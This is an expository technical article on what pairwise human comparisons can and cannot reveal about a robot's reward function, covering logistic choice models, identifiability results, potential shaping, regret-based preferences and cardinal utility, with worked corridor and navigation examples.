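# What pairwise comparisons can and cannot reveal about a reward function

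## What is learned from a comparison, and what counts as identifying a reward?

Preference-based reward learning teaches a robot what a person wants. The person watches two short pieces of behaviour, often in a simulator, and says which is better. A learning algorithm uses a number of these answers to fit a reward function, which assigns a number to each step of behaviour. The robot then plans or trains to collect as much reward as it can. The method belongs to human-robot interaction and to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system uses a reward to improve its behaviour by trial and error.

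Engineers use comparisons because other ways of specifying a reward are difficult or unreliable. A hand-written reward can go wrong in ways its author did not foresee. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a simulated car that was rewarded for high speed and learned to spin in circles instead of driving down the road. Demonstrations can be hard to give, as when a person must steer a seven-joint robot arm by remote control. People also do not always want a robot to act as they do. Drivers, for instance, want an autonomous car to be less aggressive than they are. Choosing between two clips is much easier, but each answer carries little information, since it is a single binary choice about a function that may have many continuous parameters.

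The approach took shape around 2011. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trace it to Akrour and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues, who independently proposed learning from qualitative judgements instead of numerical rewards. Two papers from 2017 then shaped much of the later work. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, worked on simulated driving and had the algorithm construct each pair of trajectories so that the rater's answer should rule out the largest volume of candidate rewards. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used a neural network as the reward function and applied it to simulated robots and Atari games. Their raters compared clips of one to two seconds and typically took three to five seconds to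 answer. About an hour of these comparisons taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, for which it is hard to write down a reward. Much the same method later became well known for training language models, under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback.

### From behaviour to a number

A trajectory is the sequence of states a robot passes through and the actions it takes, and a segment is a stretch of a trajectory. In robotics, researchers usually describe each step by a handful of features, which are measurable quantities that might matter to a person. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018) uses seven for driving, including the car's speed, its distance to other cars, its distance from the centre of the lane and its alignment with the road. The reward is a weighted sum of the features, and the robot has to learn the weights. For a robot moving among pedestrians, Tung, Wu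 and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, gave a simulated user weights of 0.30 for progress towards the goal, 0.10 for clearance from pedestrians, 0.05 for a smooth path, −0.20 for making pedestrians change course and −0.25 for collisions.

A list of features drawn up in advance may leave out something the user cares about. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (Katz, Maleki and colleagues, 2021) therefore uses a neural network to learn additional features from the same comparisons. In a driving task, this predicted people's answers better than the hand-coded features alone. Whatever form the reward takes, the return is its sum along a trajectory or segment. Some versions discount, multiplying each later reward by a further factor below one.

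A query is a pair of options that a person must choose between. In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, each query consisted of two trajectories for the user's car in a road situation with one other car. The queries came from a pool of 7,000.

People do not answer these questions with perfect consistency, so the algorithm needs a model of how answers relate to values. Nearly everyone uses the logistic choice model, which also goes by the names Bradley-Terry and Boltzmann:

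P(A preferred to B) = σ(β(V(A) − V(B))), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

V(A) is the value of option A to the person, ordinarily its return. The inverse temperature, β, controls how consistent the person's answers are. Suppose a robot earns 0.5 for every metre of progress and −1 for every second within arm's reach of a pedestrian. Clip A covers six metres and spends one second within reach, so its return is 3 − 1 = 2. Clip B covers two metres and stays out of reach, so its return is 1. With β = 1, the person prefers A with probability σ(1), about 0.73. With β = 3 the probability is about 0.95, and with β = 0 it is 0.5. Equivalently, the log-odds of choosing A are β times the difference in value. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings is used to estimate the chance that one beats the other.

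Fitting the reward means using the formula to infer the weights from the recorded answers. One can search for the weights that make those answers most probable, as Christiano and colleagues do, or start from a probability distribution over weights and update it after every answer, as Palan and colleagues do. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) describes the limiting case of a very consistent person geometrically. If the reward is a weighted sum, each answer cuts the space of possible weights in two along a flat surface, and the algorithm discards the half in which the rejected option would have scored higher. Real raters are less consistent. Christiano and colleagues added a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because people still make some mistakes even when one option is far better, whereas under the plain logistic formula the chance of a mistake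 approaches zero as the gap between the options grows.

The assumption that V is the return can be disputed. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, describe two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In one, the car is heading for the wall but has not hit it, so it has lost no reward. In the other, it escapes a likely crash with a scrape and loses a little reward. The first clip has the higher return, but most viewers would presumably prefer the second. Knox and colleagues propose that people judge a clip by how far its actions fall short of the best available, and in their grid-world delivery task this predicted human answers better than the return did. The return is still the standard choice, and most of the theory about what comparisons can reveal assumes it.

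### When the outcome is uncertain

So far, each option has been a clip showing one fixed sequence of events. A robot at work has to deal with chance events, such as whether a pedestrian steps left or right.

Suppose a robot meets a pedestrian in a narrow corridor. It can wait for the person to pass, for a reward of 0, or go ahead. If it goes ahead, it is equally likely to get past quickly, for a positive reward r, or bump the person, for a reward of −10. The numbers follow an abstract decision problem in which Knox and colleagues set the reward for the good result at 11 in one version and 9 in another. No real robot should accept an even chance of a collision, but equal probabilities keep the arithmetic simple.

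Waiting is a sure outcome. Going ahead is a lottery, an option that leads to several outcomes with given probabilities. The usual way to bring lotteries under the logistic choice model is to keep the formula and let V stand for expected utility, the utility of each outcome times its probability, summed over the outcomes:

V(A) = p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + …

If r is 11, going ahead is worth ½ × 11 + ½ × (−10) = 0.5 and waiting is worth 0. With β = 1, the probability that the person prefers the robot to go ahead should then be σ(0.5), about 0.62.

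Jeon and colleagues write their general model of human feedback in this form, with the expected reward of a distribution over trajectories in the exponent. Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, call it the noisily rational model and say it is very popular in robotics because it is simple. Tung and colleagues report that most existing approaches to preference learning assume expected utility.

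The formula rests on two assumptions about people. The first is that they weigh each outcome by exactly its probability. The second, which is easier to miss, is that the utility u they attach to an outcome when chance is involved equals the return the robot is supposed to maximise. Either assumption could be false even if a person's choices fit the logistic curve well. Kwon and colleagues give the familiar example that many people choose $100 for certain over an 80% chance of $130, although the gamble pays $104 on average.

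Another problem, which Tung and colleagues point out, is that standard queries often show one definite trajectory per option, while real-world navigation has a spread of possible outcomes. The person says how good it is to pass quickly and how good it is to wait, and the robot has to use those answers to decide whether to risk passing. Whether the answers contain enough information for that decision is a question of identifiability.

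### What unlimited answers would settle

Suppose that people with the same preferences give a hundred independent answers to the query about clips A and B, and choose A 73 times. The standard error on that proportion is a little over four percentage points, so the true probability could easily be 0.66 or 0.80. The error falls below half a point with ten thousand answers and disappears with unlimited answers. Identifiability concerns what remains unknown about the reward function even with unlimited answers.

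A reward function is identifiable from a given kind of data if unlimited data of that kind leave only one candidate. It is identifiable up to a set of changes if the remaining candidates are exactly those that the changes can turn into one another. The idea is older than reward learning. *A general theory of identification* (2020) credits Hurwicz and, separately, Koopmans and Reiersol with formalising it for statistical models in 1950.

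Knox and colleagues define unlimited comparisons as a data set in which every possible pair of segments of a given length appears infinitely often and the preference model generates each answer. They call a preference model identifiable if every reward that best fits such a data set has the same optimal policies as the true reward, where a policy is a rule for what to do in each state. This standard is looser than recovering the reward itself, and a reward can meet it while failing the stricter one, so it helps to check which standard an author is using.

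A shortage of answers and an unidentifiable reward call for different remedies. Choosing queries cleverly, as Sadigh and colleagues do, gets more out of each answer, which helps when data are scarce. But it cannot distinguish two rewards that predict the same answer to every query the algorithm can ask. Distinguishing them requires a new kind of query or an assumption from outside the data. Such assumptions are common. Christiano and colleagues, for example, rescaled their learned rewards to an average of zero and a constant spread, noting that comparisons leave the position of the rewards undetermined. With this kind of convention, the researcher chooses one candidate, though the person's answers support the others equally well.

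### When ambiguity does no harm

Some of this leftover ambiguity is harmless. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) provides a framework for determining when it is.

We can treat a data source as a function f that takes a reward function R and returns the complete data that R would generate. For comparisons, f(R) could be a table with the probability of each answer to each query. For a person who never makes a mistake, it would be a ranking of the trajectories. Rewards with the same f(R) form a group, and no algorithm can tell them apart because they generate the same data. Unlimited data reveal which group contains the true reward, but not which member of the group it is.

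The purpose for which someone wants the reward is a second function, g. It might take a reward and return the policy that is optimal under it. This function also sorts rewards into groups, each made up of rewards that lead to the same decision. Write R* for the true reward and R′ for the learned one. The data are sufficient for the purpose if

f(R′) = f(R*) implies g(R′) = g(R*).

Every reward in a group that the data do not distinguish must lead to the same decision. The robot may then have the wrong reward and still do the right thing. Skalse and colleagues call this the ambiguity tolerance of an application.

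Suppose everything in the corridor example is known except r. Going ahead is worth (r − 10)/2, so the robot should go if r is above 10 and wait if r is below 10. If the data can't distinguish r = 9 from r = 11, the robot has no basis for deciding, whereas confusing 11 with 12 is harmless because it goes ahead in both cases. Choices between sure outcomes can easily leave 9 and 11 indistinguishable, since someone who always picks the better outcome will prefer passing quickly to waiting, and waiting to a bump, at either value.

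If the corridor is wider, so that the chance of a bump falls from 50% to 5%, going ahead is worth 0.95r − 0.5, and the robot should do it whenever r exceeds about 0.53. The decision is now the same whether r is 9 or 11, so the ambiguity that mattered in the narrow corridor no longer does, even though the person has answered no further questions. Whether a reward is identified well enough therefore depends on the decision it is for and the setting in which the robot will make it. Skalse and colleagues make the corresponding point in general terms, writing that applications in different environments may tolerate different ambiguity.

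The framework also gives a way to compare sources of data. If every group under one source lies within some group under another, the first source is at least as informative. When neither source is at least as informative as the other, combining them leaves less ambiguity than either does alone, which is the formal reason for mixing different kinds of question.

All of this depends on having the right f. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that real data sets are finite and that people are unlikely to answer exactly as the algorithm assumes. The second problem is more troubling for human-robot interaction, because if people answer by a different rule, more data will not correct the mistake, and the algorithm may assign more and more confidence to a group that does not contain the true reward. Even when the assumed rule is correct, how much the data can reveal about the reward depends heavily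 on how large the groups are. For comparisons of returns, Skalse and colleagues work out which changes to a reward keep it in the same group.

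## Which changes to a reward leave every comparison the same?

Suppose someone adds the same constant, c, to the value of every option. Under the logistic choice model an answer depends only on the difference between two values, and

(V(A) + c) − (V(B) + c) = V(A) − V(B).

The constant cancels, so the probability of every answer stays the same. The probabilities would not change if clips A and B, worth 2 and 1 in the pedestrian example, were worth 102 and 101, or −8 and −9. A comparison shows which clip the person thought was better, but not whether they thought either was any good.

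Multiplying every value by a positive constant k changes the difference to k(V(A) − V(B)), which has the same sign as before, so a person who never makes a mistake gives the same answer to every query. If the person follows the logistic model instead, the choice probabilities change. Doubling the values of A and B raises the chance of choosing A from 0.73 to 0.88, but the learner can only detect this if it already knows β, because halving β would bring the chance back to 0.73.

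Drago, Mussi and Metelli (2026) make the same distinction in *Online Compatible Reward Identification from Preference Feedback*: logistic answers determine the reward up to a shift, while error-free answers determine it up to a shift and a stretch. They give the second case only as an example, and error-free answers in fact determine the reward less closely than that. In the narrow corridor, these answers would be the same whether a quick pass was worth 9 or 11, yet no combination of shifting and stretching turns the values −10, 0 and 9 into −10, 0 and 11.

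How much a shift matters in practice depends partly on how the engineer writes the reward. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, doubling all the weights rescales it. Adding a constant to every step requires a feature that takes the same value on every step, and many robot rewards have none. Without one, the engineer has ruled out the shift by assumption. A neural network that outputs a reward for each step has no such restriction.

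### Changes that cancel along a trajectory

A robot collects reward step by step, and this makes room for a subtler change. One can add a different number to each step and choose the numbers so that they cancel by the end of the trajectory. The method is called potential shaping. Pick any function Φ that gives a number, the potential, to each state, and set

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

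where s is the state before the step, a the action, s′ the state after it, and γ the discount factor. Write G for the return of a segment that runs for n steps from state s₀ to state sₙ. The potential of every state in between enters twice with opposite signs, which leaves

G′ = G + γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

For a complete trajectory, the middle term, γⁿΦ(sₙ), disappears. If the task ends, it ends in a terminal state, where the potential is zero by definition. If it never ends, γⁿ shrinks to zero. The return therefore changes by −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state.

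In an example with three states, a delivery robot starts in a lobby and has to reach a lift, where its task ends. It can go straight there through a crowd or take a side corridor. Let γ be 0.9, and let the potential be 4 in the lobby, 20 in the corridor and 0 at the lift.

| Step | Original reward | Added by shaping | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lobby to corridor | −1 | 0.9 × 20 − 4 = 14 | 13 |
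| Corridor to lift | 10 | 0 − 20 = −20 | −10 |
| Lobby to lift | 6 | 0 − 4 = −4 | 2 |

Under the original reward, going round earns −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8 and going straight earns 6. Under the new one, going round earns 13 + 0.9 × (−10) = 4 and going straight earns 2. Both returns fall by 4, which is the potential of the lobby. The gap between them is still 2, so a person comparing the two routes gives each answer with the same probability as before, and going round is still the robot's better route.

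Read step by step, however, the new reward seems to favor being in the corridor and penalize reaching the lift. Anyone who inspected it to find out what the person values would be misled, though it is perfectly good for choosing a route. This holds for potential shaping in general. Skalse and colleagues credit the method to Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), who proved that it preserves the optimal policies in every environment.

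Comparing shorter clips would reveal the change. Suppose the person compares the step from the corridor to the lift with the step from the lobby to the corridor. The original reward gives the first step 10 and the second −1. The new reward gives them −10 and 13, so the person's usual answer reverses. Which changes go undetected therefore depends on which pieces of behaviour people compare.

### What each kind of data leaves open

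Skalse and colleagues work this out for six kinds of data. They call a step impossible if the environment never produces it, and unreachable if no possible trajectory from a starting state includes it. Full trajectories begin in a starting state, whereas segments can begin anywhere.

| Unlimited data of this kind | Changes to the reward that the data cannot detect |
|---|---|
| Exact returns of full trajectories (Theorem 3.7) | Potential shaping with a potential of zero in every starting state; any change on unreachable steps |
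| Logistic comparisons of segments (3.8) | Any change on impossible steps, and no others |
| Logistic comparisons of full trajectories (3.9) | Potential shaping with the same potential in every starting state; any change on unreachable steps |
| Noiseless comparisons of segments (3.10) | In every environment: positive scaling and any change on impossible steps. In some environments: any change that keeps the order of the step rewards and keeps zero at zero |
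| Noiseless comparisons of full trajectories (3.11) | At least these: potential shaping with the same potential in every starting state, positive scaling, any change on unreachable steps |
| Noiseless comparisons of lotteries over full trajectories (3.12) | Potential shaping with the same potential in every starting state; positive scaling; any change on unreachable steps |

These results rest on strong assumptions. People must judge options by their returns, or by expected returns for lotteries. Any noise in their answers must follow the logistic formula exactly, and the learner must know β. The learner must also have unlimited data, so that it has the exact probability of each answer. Finally, the results assume a single environment and a single discount factor, both fixed.

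The result for logistic comparisons of segments is surprisingly strong, since it leaves neither a shift nor a scale. The proof shows where the extra information comes from. It takes a single step and compares it with a segment of length zero, which consists of one state, no action and a return of 0. If the person prefers the step with probability p, then

R(s, a, s′) = (1/β) ln(p / (1 − p)).

With β = 1 and p = 0.73, the step is worth about 1. The empty segment provides the zero point that comparisons normally lack, and the known β provides the unit. A real study is unlikely to have either, because nobody asks a rater whether a clip is better than no clip at all, and engineers seldom know β. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on allowing very flexible comparisons, and leave the effect of a minimum or maximum segment length to future work.

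Noiseless comparisons leave more about the reward undetermined than logistic ones, because only logistic choice probabilities carry information about the size of a difference. How much more depends on the environment. If a robot has two actions, worth 1 and 1.9, and γ is 0.9, then doing the first action twice earns 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9, the same as doing the second once. A person's indifference between these two segments fixes the ratio of the rewards and leaves only their scale undetermined. Skalse and colleagues use this example to show that the smaller set of changes is sometimes all that remains, though the example depends on an exact tie and on segments of different lengths.

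When every segment has the same length, even noiseless answers can fail to identify the best behavior in a simple task without chance events. The following example uses round numbers and is based on a recipe from Knox and colleagues. A robot can leave a room directly, for a reward of −10, or take a two-step detour that earns −4 per step. The detour is better because it totals −8. If each detour step earned −6 instead, the detour would total −12 and the direct exit would be better. A person who compares single steps prefers a detour step to the direct exit in both cases, so their answers are the same and can't be used to tell which route is better.

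Comparing the complete routes would show which is best. As Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) observe in *ResponseRank*, the best policy in a deterministic task depends only on the order of the returns. When outcomes are uncertain, as in the narrow corridor, the sizes of the gaps between returns also matter.

For noiseless comparisons of full trajectories, Theorem 3.11 gives only a partial list of the changes that always go undetected. Skalse and colleagues note that there are others in at least some environments, and nobody has yet described the full set. For lotteries, the full set is known. If a person ranks lotteries by expected return, the only changes to the return that preserve every ranking are adding a constant and multiplying by a positive constant. This is von Neumann and Morgenstern's classical theorem, and Skalse and colleagues show that these changes to the return correspond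 to potential shaping and scaling of the step rewards.

Potential shaping and positive scaling never change which policy is best in a given environment. So if a robot will work in the environment where it learned, logistic comparisons of full trajectories or arbitrary segments are in principle enough to identify the best policy, as are comparisons of lotteries. Noiseless comparisons of segments are not always enough.

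### When a shift changes the task

Researchers usually show clips of equal length, and Knox and colleagues prove that this can hide a harmful shift in the reward. Without discounting, adding a constant c to the reward of every step raises the total reward of an n-step clip by c × n. Both clips in a query have the same length, so the additions cancel and no answer changes, whether or not the person makes mistakes.

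Adding a constant to the reward for every step doesn't change the robot's behaviour if every episode lasts equally long, because all its options gain the same amount. It can change behaviour in tasks that can end early, such as reaching a goal. Suppose the robot receives −1 for every step until it arrives. A route of five steps totals −5 and a route of nine totals −9, so it takes the shorter one. If 2 is added to every step, the routes total 5 and 9. The robot now takes the longer route, and it would receive even more by never arriving. Comparisons of equal-length clips are consistent with both rewards, even though only the first makes the robot go to its goal.

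Potential shaping explains why only tasks that end have this problem. In a discounted task that never ends, adding c to every step is the same as shaping with a constant potential of −c/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 and c = 2, the potential is −20, and each step gains 0.9 × (−20) + 20 = 2. A terminal state must have a potential of zero, so this potential is not allowed in a task that can end, and the guarantee that the best policy stays the same no longer applies.

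Rescaling the learned reward to an average of zero, as Christiano and colleagues did, does not solve this problem. A reward of −1 on every step would become 0 on every step, and the robot would gain nothing by reaching the goal. Knox and colleagues suggest that the problem may partly explain why researchers often force their tasks to have a fixed length. In their own grid-world tasks with early endings, learning under the return model performed "catastrophically poorly" with both simulated and human answers unless they added a stopgap correction.

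Comparing a different pair of clips could reveal the shift. In one, the robot reaches the goal after one step and stops. In the other, it keeps moving for two steps. If the person counts the time after arrival as worth nothing, the clips are worth −1 and −2 under the original reward and 1 and 2 under the shifted one, so the preference reverses. This happens because the clips contain different numbers of rewarded steps, even though they take the same time to watch.

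### Comparing mistakes

Knox and colleagues offer another way out, which is their proposal that people judge a clip by its shortfall from the best available actions instead of by its return. They call the shortfall regret. Write V*(s) for the expected return from state s if the robot acts optimally from there on, and Q*(s, a) for the expected return if it first takes action a and then acts optimally. The regret of a clip is the sum, over its steps, of

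V*(s) − Q*(s, a).

An optimal action adds zero to the sum, and every other action adds a positive amount. The person prefers clip A to clip B with probability σ(regret(B) − regret(A)).

If the robot that receives −1 per step starts five steps from its goal, V* is −5 there. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal and ends three steps away. In the other it takes two steps back and ends seven steps away. Both clips have a return of −2, so the return model predicts an even split. Without chance events, the regret of a clip is the value of its first state minus the sum of its return and the value of its last state. For the first clip this is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0, and for the second it is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. The regret model therefore predicts that about 98% of answers will favour the first clip, which is surely closer to what people would say. If the robot received +1 per step instead, moving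 towards the goal would be the mistake and the prediction would reverse, so the answers distinguish the two rewards.

Knox and colleagues prove that the regret model is identifiable in the looser sense, meaning that unlimited comparisons determine which policies are optimal. The theorem covers any rule under which people choose the clip with less regret more than half the time and split evenly when regrets are equal, so it doesn't require logistic noise, or any noise. Zero is the lowest possible regret, so the clips at the top of the person's ranking are exactly those made up of optimal actions, and the learner can use them to identify the best actions in each state. The theorem holds even if the learner doesn't know the discount factor. Comparing single steps by return could never reveal that factor, because a single step involves no delay.

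The drawback of the regret model is its demanding assumption that raters can recognise good and bad decisions on sight. Knox and colleagues accept that this will be less true in domains where people have less expertise. The assumption is reasonable in a grid world with a visible goal, but harder to believe of someone watching a seven-joint arm reach around an obstacle, who may not know whether a better motion existed.

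The model also assumes that people ignore luck. In the narrow corridor, the robot makes the same decision to go ahead whether it slips past the pedestrian or bumps into them, so a person who judges by regret is indifferent between the two clips. Many people would surely prefer the one without the bump. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either the decision or the outcome, and that training and interface design influence which they judge. If so, researchers have some control over whether the assumption holds, but would need to check it for each study.

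### Options and features that no query contrasts

Even a perfect model of the rater is no help with a comparison nobody makes. Drago and colleagues describe the problem with simple algebra. If the learner knows the probability p that a person prefers A to B, and β is 1, the answer gives one equation:

V(A) − V(B) = ln(p / (1 − p)).

Four options have four unknown values. Comparing the first with the second, the second with the third, and the third with the fourth gives three independent equations, which determine every difference between the values. No further comparison can determine the shift common to all four values. In general, n options need n − 1 independent equations to determine every difference.

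We can draw each option as a dot and each query as a line joining two dots. The queries determine all the differences in value if the lines connect every dot to every other, directly or through other dots. If the drawing splits into separate pieces, we can add a different constant to the values in each piece without changing any answer. Suppose raters compare two kitchen clips, worth 1 and 3, only with each other, and two corridor clips, worth 2 and 5, only with each other. Raising both kitchen values by 10 changes no answer. The robot can still learn the best behavior in each place, but the answers give it no basis for choosing which place to work in. A single query comparing a kitchen clip with a corridor clip would fix the values of the two groups relative to each other, provided the answers give information about the size of the difference.

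Drago and colleagues also consider the case where people never make mistakes. They show that if one query is removed from a set that is just sufficient for some reward, there is an environment in which the error can be as large as the whole range of rewards. This happens because the learner can no longer tell which of two trajectories the person would prefer.

A reward built from features behaves differently, because the kitchen and the corridor share the same weights. If speed matters equally in both, comparisons in the kitchen also say something about the corridor. But a query is informative only about features on which its two options differ. Write w for the list of weights and φ(A) for the feature totals of option A. The difference in value is

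w · (φ(A) − φ(B)),

the sum of each weight times the difference in its feature. Suppose the robot's motor gets louder as it speeds up, so that in every query the difference in noise is exactly twice the difference in speed. A weight of 3 on speed and −1 on noise then gives 3 − 2 = 1 for each unit of extra speed. So does a weight of 1 on speed and 0 on noise. The first person minds the noise and the second doesn't, yet they answer every query alike. An engineer who wants to know whether a quieter motor is worth the money would get opposite advice from the two rewards.

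In this example, twice the speed minus the noise never differs between the two options in a query. Adding any multiple of such a combination to the reward leaves every answer the same, so more queries of the same kind won't help. The learner needs queries whose feature differences, taken together, cover every direction in which the weights could vary. The hidden shift in goal-reaching tasks is a special case, since the number of steps is a feature that never differs between clips of equal length.

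Such queries may be hard to produce on a real robot, because the experimenter can't control how much noise its motor makes. Drago and colleagues assume that the learner can construct any trajectory, and they name this as a limitation of their method. A simulator gives more freedom, but this helps only if people judge a simulated fast, silent robot as they would a real one.

### Rewards that agree in one environment and disagree in another

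An ambiguity that is harmless in one environment can matter in another. In the lobby example, going round by the corridor is better under both the original and the shaped rewards when the discount factor is 0.9. At 0.5, the original reward gives −1 + 0.5 × 10 = 4 for going round and 6 for going straight, so the robot should go straight. The shaped reward gives 13 + 0.5 × (−10) = 8 for going round and 2 for going straight, so the robot should go round. The person's comparisons of full routes were made at 0.9 and could not have distinguished the two rewards.

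Even a small change in the discount factor can reverse the choice of route. Moving it from 0.9 to γ₂ adds (0.9 − γ₂) × Φ(corridor) to the gap between the routes, on top of any change in the gap under the original reward. Φ(corridor) can be any number, so a change of 0.01 can be enough. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove a general version of this result in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which studies how to infer rewards from demonstrated behaviour. If a source of data cannot detect potential shaping at one discount factor, it cannot guarantee the right policy at any other, unless actions have no effect on what happens next.

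Comparisons of full trajectories also don't constrain the rewards for steps that were unreachable during training. If a door was locked throughout training and someone later unlocks it, the robot acts on whatever rewards the learning algorithm happened to assign to the steps behind it.

Two rewards that agree on a choice can also disagree once the probabilities of the outcomes change. In the narrow corridor, where the chance of a bump is 50%, a quick pass is worth 11 and a bump −10, so going ahead is worth 0.5 on average. If the two rewards are swapped, so that the robot earns 11 for bumping the pedestrian and −10 for getting past, the average is still 0.5 and going ahead still beats waiting. In the wide corridor, where the chance of a bump is 5%, going ahead is worth 0.95 × 11 + 0.05 × (−10) = 9.95 under the true reward but 0.95 × (−10) + 0.05 × 11 = −8.95 under the swapped one, so the robot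 with the swapped reward waits when it should go.

Skalse and colleagues call a change of this kind S′-redistribution, after the symbol for the state in which a step ends. It moves reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the action's average reward the same. Their Theorem 4.2 considers actions whose outcome probabilities differ between an old and a new environment. For any choice of average rewards for these actions in the new environment, some reward function produces them and still matches the true averages in the old one. Data that redistribution leaves unchanged therefore do not constrain these actions' average rewards in the new environment. Skalse and Abate add that a difference in a single state is enough to rule out a guarantee, however similar the two environments are otherwise.

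Demonstrations are data of this kind, because a person who acts well on average behaves identically under both rewards. Comparisons of returns can rule out the swapped reward, since a person only has to compare a clip of a pass with a clip of a bump. Regret comparisons reveal less. Regret depends only on the gap between V* and Q*, both of which are averages over outcomes, and Skalse and colleagues prove that this gap is the same for any two rewards that differ by redistribution or by potential shaping. A person who judges by regret can therefore teach a robot the best policy for the narrow corridor without giving it any basis for acting in the wide one.

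Theorem 4.2 applies only if the reward for a step can depend on the state where the step ends. If it depends only on the starting state and the action, no reward can be redistributed and this problem disappears. Skalse and colleagues point out that researchers often write rewards in this narrower form for convenience, and thereby assume that the person's true reward has the same form. That assumption is hard to defend among pedestrians, because the same step forward may deserve 11 or −10 depending on whether someone turns out to be in the way.

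## Do inconsistent answers show how strongly someone prefers?

The results of Skalse and colleagues imply that a learner can find out more from people who make mistakes than from people who never do, because under the logistic model mistakes become rarer as the gap in value between two options grows.

Economists distinguish ordinal information, which covers only which option is better, from cardinal information, which also covers how large one difference is relative to another. For much of the twentieth century, most economists held that choices supply only ordinal information. Baccelli and Mongin (2016), in *Choice-based cardinal utility*, trace this view to Pareto and his followers and quote Allen, who wrote in 1935 that the intensity of a preference "cannot be expressed in terms of the individual's acts of choice" and that only introspection or questioning could support claims about it.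 If mistakes measure intensity, Allen was wrong, and ordinary comparisons might be enough to teach a robot which risks to take.

### Why the order of outcomes is not enough

In the narrow corridor, waiting is worth 0 and a bump is worth −10. The robot should go ahead if a quick pass is worth 11 and wait if it is worth 9, but error-free answers are the same in both cases. A learner could therefore fit every answer, infer 9 when the true value is 11, and wrongly choose to wait. Knox and colleagues use this example to prove that error-free comparisons of returns can fail to identify the best policy, no matter how many are collected.

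The same answers would fit a pass worth 0.01 or 1,000 as well as one worth 9 or 11, because any increasing transformation of the values preserves their order. To decide, the robot needs to know whether a pass is better than waiting by more than a bump is worse than waiting. If a pass and a bump are not equally likely, it needs to know the ratio of those two differences.

### From frequencies to gaps

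The log-odds of a logistic answer, ln(p / (1 − p)), equal β times the gap in value. Dividing the log-odds for one query by those for another therefore cancels β and leaves the ratio of the two gaps. With β = 0.1, people would choose as follows:

| Answer | If a pass is worth 11 | If a pass is worth 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Pass over waiting | 75.0% (log-odds 1.1) | 71.1% (log-odds 0.9) |
| Waiting over a bump | 73.1% (log-odds 1.0) | 73.1% (log-odds 1.0) |

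The robot should go ahead if a pass is worth 11, since the gain is then 1.1 times the loss, but wait if a pass is worth 9, since the gain is then only 0.9 times the loss. It can tell which to do from the frequencies, but not from error-free answers.

However, a researcher would need roughly 4,000 answers to each query before the difference between 75.0% and 73.1% reached twice its standard error. The example also assumes that raters would choose a bump over waiting 27% of the time, which is hard to believe. With β = 1 they would choose the bump about once in 22,000 answers, and no robotics study is likely to collect enough data to estimate so small a rate. Mistakes are rarest when one outcome is much worse than another, which is also when an accurate estimate of the difference matters most for a robot.

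Davidson and Marschak (1958), in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*, consider someone who always prefers six cents to five and $5,000 to nothing. The choice probability is 1 in both cases. If equal probabilities meant equal differences in value, one extra cent would be worth as much to this person as $5,000. Davidson and Marschak therefore restrict their theory to pairs of options on which people's choices sometimes vary.

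A researcher can try to get round this by adding outcomes between waiting and a bump, such as passing uncomfortably close or brushing a sleeve. If people waver between neighbouring outcomes, the learner can estimate each small gap and add up the estimates. This works only if gaps estimated from mistakes are additive, which the researcher can check.

### When nobody knows the shape of the error curve

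The logistic curve is only one way in which mistakes might depend on value. More generally, suppose that

P(A preferred to B) = F(u(A) − u(B)),

where F rises with the gap and equals ½ when the gap is zero. Statisticians call F the link function, and we can think of it as the person's error curve. Some kinds of error have no such curve. If a person picked the worse option 10% of the time whether the gap was large or small, their mistakes would show nothing about its size. Skalse and colleagues accordingly warn that the cardinal information in logistic noise "will not hold for many other kinds of decision noise".

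The economist Gerard Debreu proved that a learner can do without the shape of F if the set of options is rich enough. The result belongs to Debreu's *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility* (1958). Write P(a, b) for the probability that a person chooses a over b. As Davidson and Marschak set out the theorem, it requires that:

- P(a, b) and P(b, a) sum to 1, and both lie strictly between 0 and 1;
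- if P(a, b) ≥ P(c, d), then P(a, c) ≥ P(b, d);
- if P(b, a) ≤ q ≤ P(c, a), there is some option d for which P(d, a) = q;
- P(a, c) depends continuously on P(a, b) and P(b, c).

The requirement about a, b, c and d in the second line is called the quadruple condition. It mirrors the fact about subtraction that if a − b is at least c − d, then a − c is at least b − d. The third line makes the set rich by guaranteeing an option for every intermediate frequency.

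When these conditions hold, there is a utility function u such that P(a, b) ≥ P(c, d) exactly when u(a) − u(b) ≥ u(c) − u(d). Any other function that does this differs from u only by a shift and a positive scale factor. The learner assumes nothing else about the error curve, and can find its shape afterwards by plotting the observed frequencies against the differences in u.

This method treats equal choice frequencies as a sign of equal gaps in utility. Suppose researchers find an outcome m, perhaps a slow pass after a long delay, such that people choose a quick pass over m exactly as often as they choose m over a bump. Then m lies halfway in utility between the quick pass and the bump, whatever the curve. An even chance of a quick pass or a bump has the same expected utility as m, so the robot should go ahead if people usually prefer m to waiting. The researchers can handle other probabilities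 by finding further midpoints on each side of m, which mark off quarters and eighths.

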